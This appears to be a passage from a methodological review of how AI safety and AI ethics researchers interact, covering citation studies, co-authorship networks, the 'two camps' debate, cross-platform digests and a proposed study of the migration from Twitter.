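Weissburg and colleagues used reviewers' scores, available for 939 pairs, to check whether the two curators simply pick better papers, and found no significant difference between shared and unshared papers. The curators shared half of their picks within a day of release and 95% within a week, too soon to have waited to see which papers were popular with other researchers.

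Still, reviewers' scores miss some differences between papers. A paper with a striking demonstration could get ordinary reviews yet attract both a tweet and many citations. When the team used the scores to adjust for such hidden differences, the estimated effect of sharing shrank but didn't disappear. Weissburg and colleagues mention randomised trials in other fields that found no significant effect of tweets on citations, but argue that machine learning researchers use X much more and publish much faster. That argument is reasonable, but only a randomised trial in machine learning would settle the question.

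These citation counts measure how much attention a paper gets, but not which groups it comes from. If a tweet brings a paper on AI risk ten extra citations, all from other AI safety researchers, it hasn't increased contact between groups. Researchers could use the same matched pairs to count only citations from outside each paper's field. That would show whether accounts like AK's bring different groups to the same papers or only make papers more popular with people who would have read them anyway.

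### Joint papers

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties join people with the same label, which is equivalent to an E-I index of about −0.66. Their safety and ethics groups are similar in size, so random pairing would give an index close to zero.

Some of that gap comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled authors. A joint paper's keywords count towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to get the same label automatically. Someone who wrote only safety papers can't have a tie to someone who wrote only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both purely safety and purely ethics. Any ties between the groups must involve people with mixed records, whom Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned to the closer side.

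Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with shuffled labels and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance. But shuffling also breaks the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels, so the comparison doesn't correct for that connection. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they didn't write together. The true separation may still be large, but 83.1% probably overstates it.

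They also found a gap, though a less pronounced one, when they measured how many co-author links separate two people. Five links or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. But the figure was 52.9% even when the field labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence comes from the co-authorship network as a whole, in which a few people write with many others. It would still matter if those people left, but they aren't mainly specialists in connecting safety with ethics.

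### Whether safety and ethics are two camps

Most of these measurements require someone to decide which groups exist. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that dividing people into a safety camp and an ethics camp creates a false binary. It begins with the pause letter, which more than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers criticised the letter for focusing too much on speculative dangers and too little on harm the AI industry was already causing.

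According to the stereotypes, ethics people think the causes of harm are social and dismiss recent progress in AI as hype, while safety people think the problem is technical and believe the hype. Bristow and colleagues point out that people also disagree about open models, the power of AI companies, how much control individuals should have over AI, and whether anyone can change the course of a technology. A person's view on one of these questions doesn't always predict their views on the others. For example, someone might expect extremely capable AI within a few years but worry mainly about the power it will give its owners.

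The supposed camps also agree that technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same regulations. Their names are misleading too, since using "safety" only for the risk of extinction implies that a biased police system isn't a safety problem for the people it misidentifies.

Bristow and colleagues accept that some differences between safety researchers and ethics scholars are real. The most important may be how likely they think it is that AI will escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while ethics scholars tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This leads them to disagree about how to spend money, even when they share the same goals. Their goals often differ somewhat too. Safety researchers tend to give weight to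 the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics scholars to those who are worst off.

The argument is convincing about opinions but less informative about contact, since two people can agree on most policies and never speak. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the two communities have often had little real interaction, which makes it easier for them to talk past each other. Roytburg and Miller's data are consistent with this, since collaboration mostly seems to stay within each community even though many authors had used both safety and ethics keywords.

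Bristow and colleagues worry that forcing people to choose a side makes the conflict worse, because people with mixed views can explain each group to the other. These people may also be the ones who run bridging accounts. Sorting everyone into two groups would hide them, so studies should let people belong to both groups or neither.

The score also depends on how many groups a researcher uses. In the earlier example, 1,000 replies among members of A and B gave a score of −0.20. Suppose a researcher divides each group into two equal camps by opinion, and half of each group's internal replies are between its two camps. Of the same 1,000 replies, 700 are now between groups and 300 within them, so the score rises to +0.40 even though nobody has changed whom they talk to. Random replies among four equal groups would score +0.50, so there is still slightly more contact within groups than chance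 would produce, though a reader looking only at the raw score could conclude the opposite.

### What carries arguments between platforms

People on different sites can still see each other's arguments when somebody copies them across. Cross-posting is the simplest way to do this, but it often produces two separate discussions. If a researcher posts the same summary on X and Bluesky, an engineer may object to it on X and an ethics scholar on Bluesky. The researcher sees both objections, but neither critic sees the other's unless the researcher relays it, perhaps by writing "someone on Bluesky pointed out" on X.

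LessWrong's transcripts of LeCun's 2019 and 2023 debates preserved each exchange in full, but his critics on the forum had to guess how he would answer them.

Digests regularly carry arguments from one platform to another. Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, which also appears on LessWrong, quotes X posts at length and adds his comments and links. A reader with no X account can use it to follow a week's arguments, often with more context than a ranked feed would provide. But readers depend on one person's selection. After Mowshowitz promised to stop covering LeCun, for example, anyone who relied on the newsletter could expect to see less of the best-known critic of AI safety.

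A digest mainly shows one group what another is saying, and mostly in one direction. Suppose a researcher takes 100 X posts quoted in digests and finds that 30 are by people outside AI safety. LessWrong users comment on all 30, but only two of the original writers answer. The digests have been useful, because thousands of forum readers have seen what outsiders think. But an E-I index of replies would hardly change, because so few of the outsiders took part. The other 28 also had no chance to correct a misreading, which is one of the main benefits of arguing with someone directly.

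### The missing study

No published study seems to follow AI safety accounts from Twitter to other platforms and record whom they talk to. It would need:

- A list of people who were active on Twitter before October 2022, including AI safety researchers, ethics scholars, machine learning researchers and company staff, with labels that don't depend on whom they reply to.
- Their accounts on Bluesky, Mastodon, Threads and LessWrong.
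- Dated replies on every site, from at least a year before Musk's purchase to the present.
- A record of deleted accounts and blocks, so that a missing reply isn't mistaken for a lack of interest.
- A sample of replies sorted by tone, to separate discussion from abuse.

Matching people's accounts across platforms is feasible, since Quelle and colleagues did it for tens of thousands of academics. Pseudonyms on LessWrong would make it harder. Bluesky's data are also easy to get. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) used starter packs to find groups that included 1,826 accounts in AI research, 588 anti-AI activists and 349 pro-AI activists. It then collected the members' posts from January 2025 to August 2026, and the lists of accounts each member followed and blocked.

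Few people were in more than one of these groups. Of the anti-AI activists, 3.9% were also in the AI research group, as were 8.9% of the pro-AI activists. This overlap reflects how the makers of starter packs classify people, and is weak evidence of whether the groups talk. Huynh and colleagues report follows within each group (about 103 per member in AI research and 35 among the anti-AI activists) but not between groups. They used the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to study how interest in an event spreads, and found that the groups that reacted most strongly weren't always the ones in which the news spread most easily from member to member.

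The same kind of data could be used to measure contact between groups. Comparing follows between groups with follows within them would give an E-I index for attention, and the block lists would show which groups block each other. Replies would show how much the groups talk to each other. The groups would need to be redefined, because none of the six AI-related ones separates AI safety from AI ethics.

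The study would also have to separate the effect of changing platforms from the effect of ChatGPT. It could compare pairs of people who used to reply to each other. Suppose pairs in which both people stayed on X exchanged 20% fewer replies after two years, and pairs in which one person left exchanged 70% fewer, counting every site. The difference would suggest that leaving reduced contact. If replies had fallen equally in both groups, people had probably lost interest in each other or become busy with newcomers. Even a clear difference wouldn't be conclusive, because someone tired of an opponent may leave partly for that reason.

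Replies posted on Twitter before the purchase are the hardest data to obtain. Jess and Bayhan's data begin in March 2023, almost five months after the purchase. Free research access ended in 2023, and a new collection would miss conversations with people who have since deleted their accounts. The best source would be a dataset that a team collected for another purpose in 2021 or 2022 and still has, if one exists.
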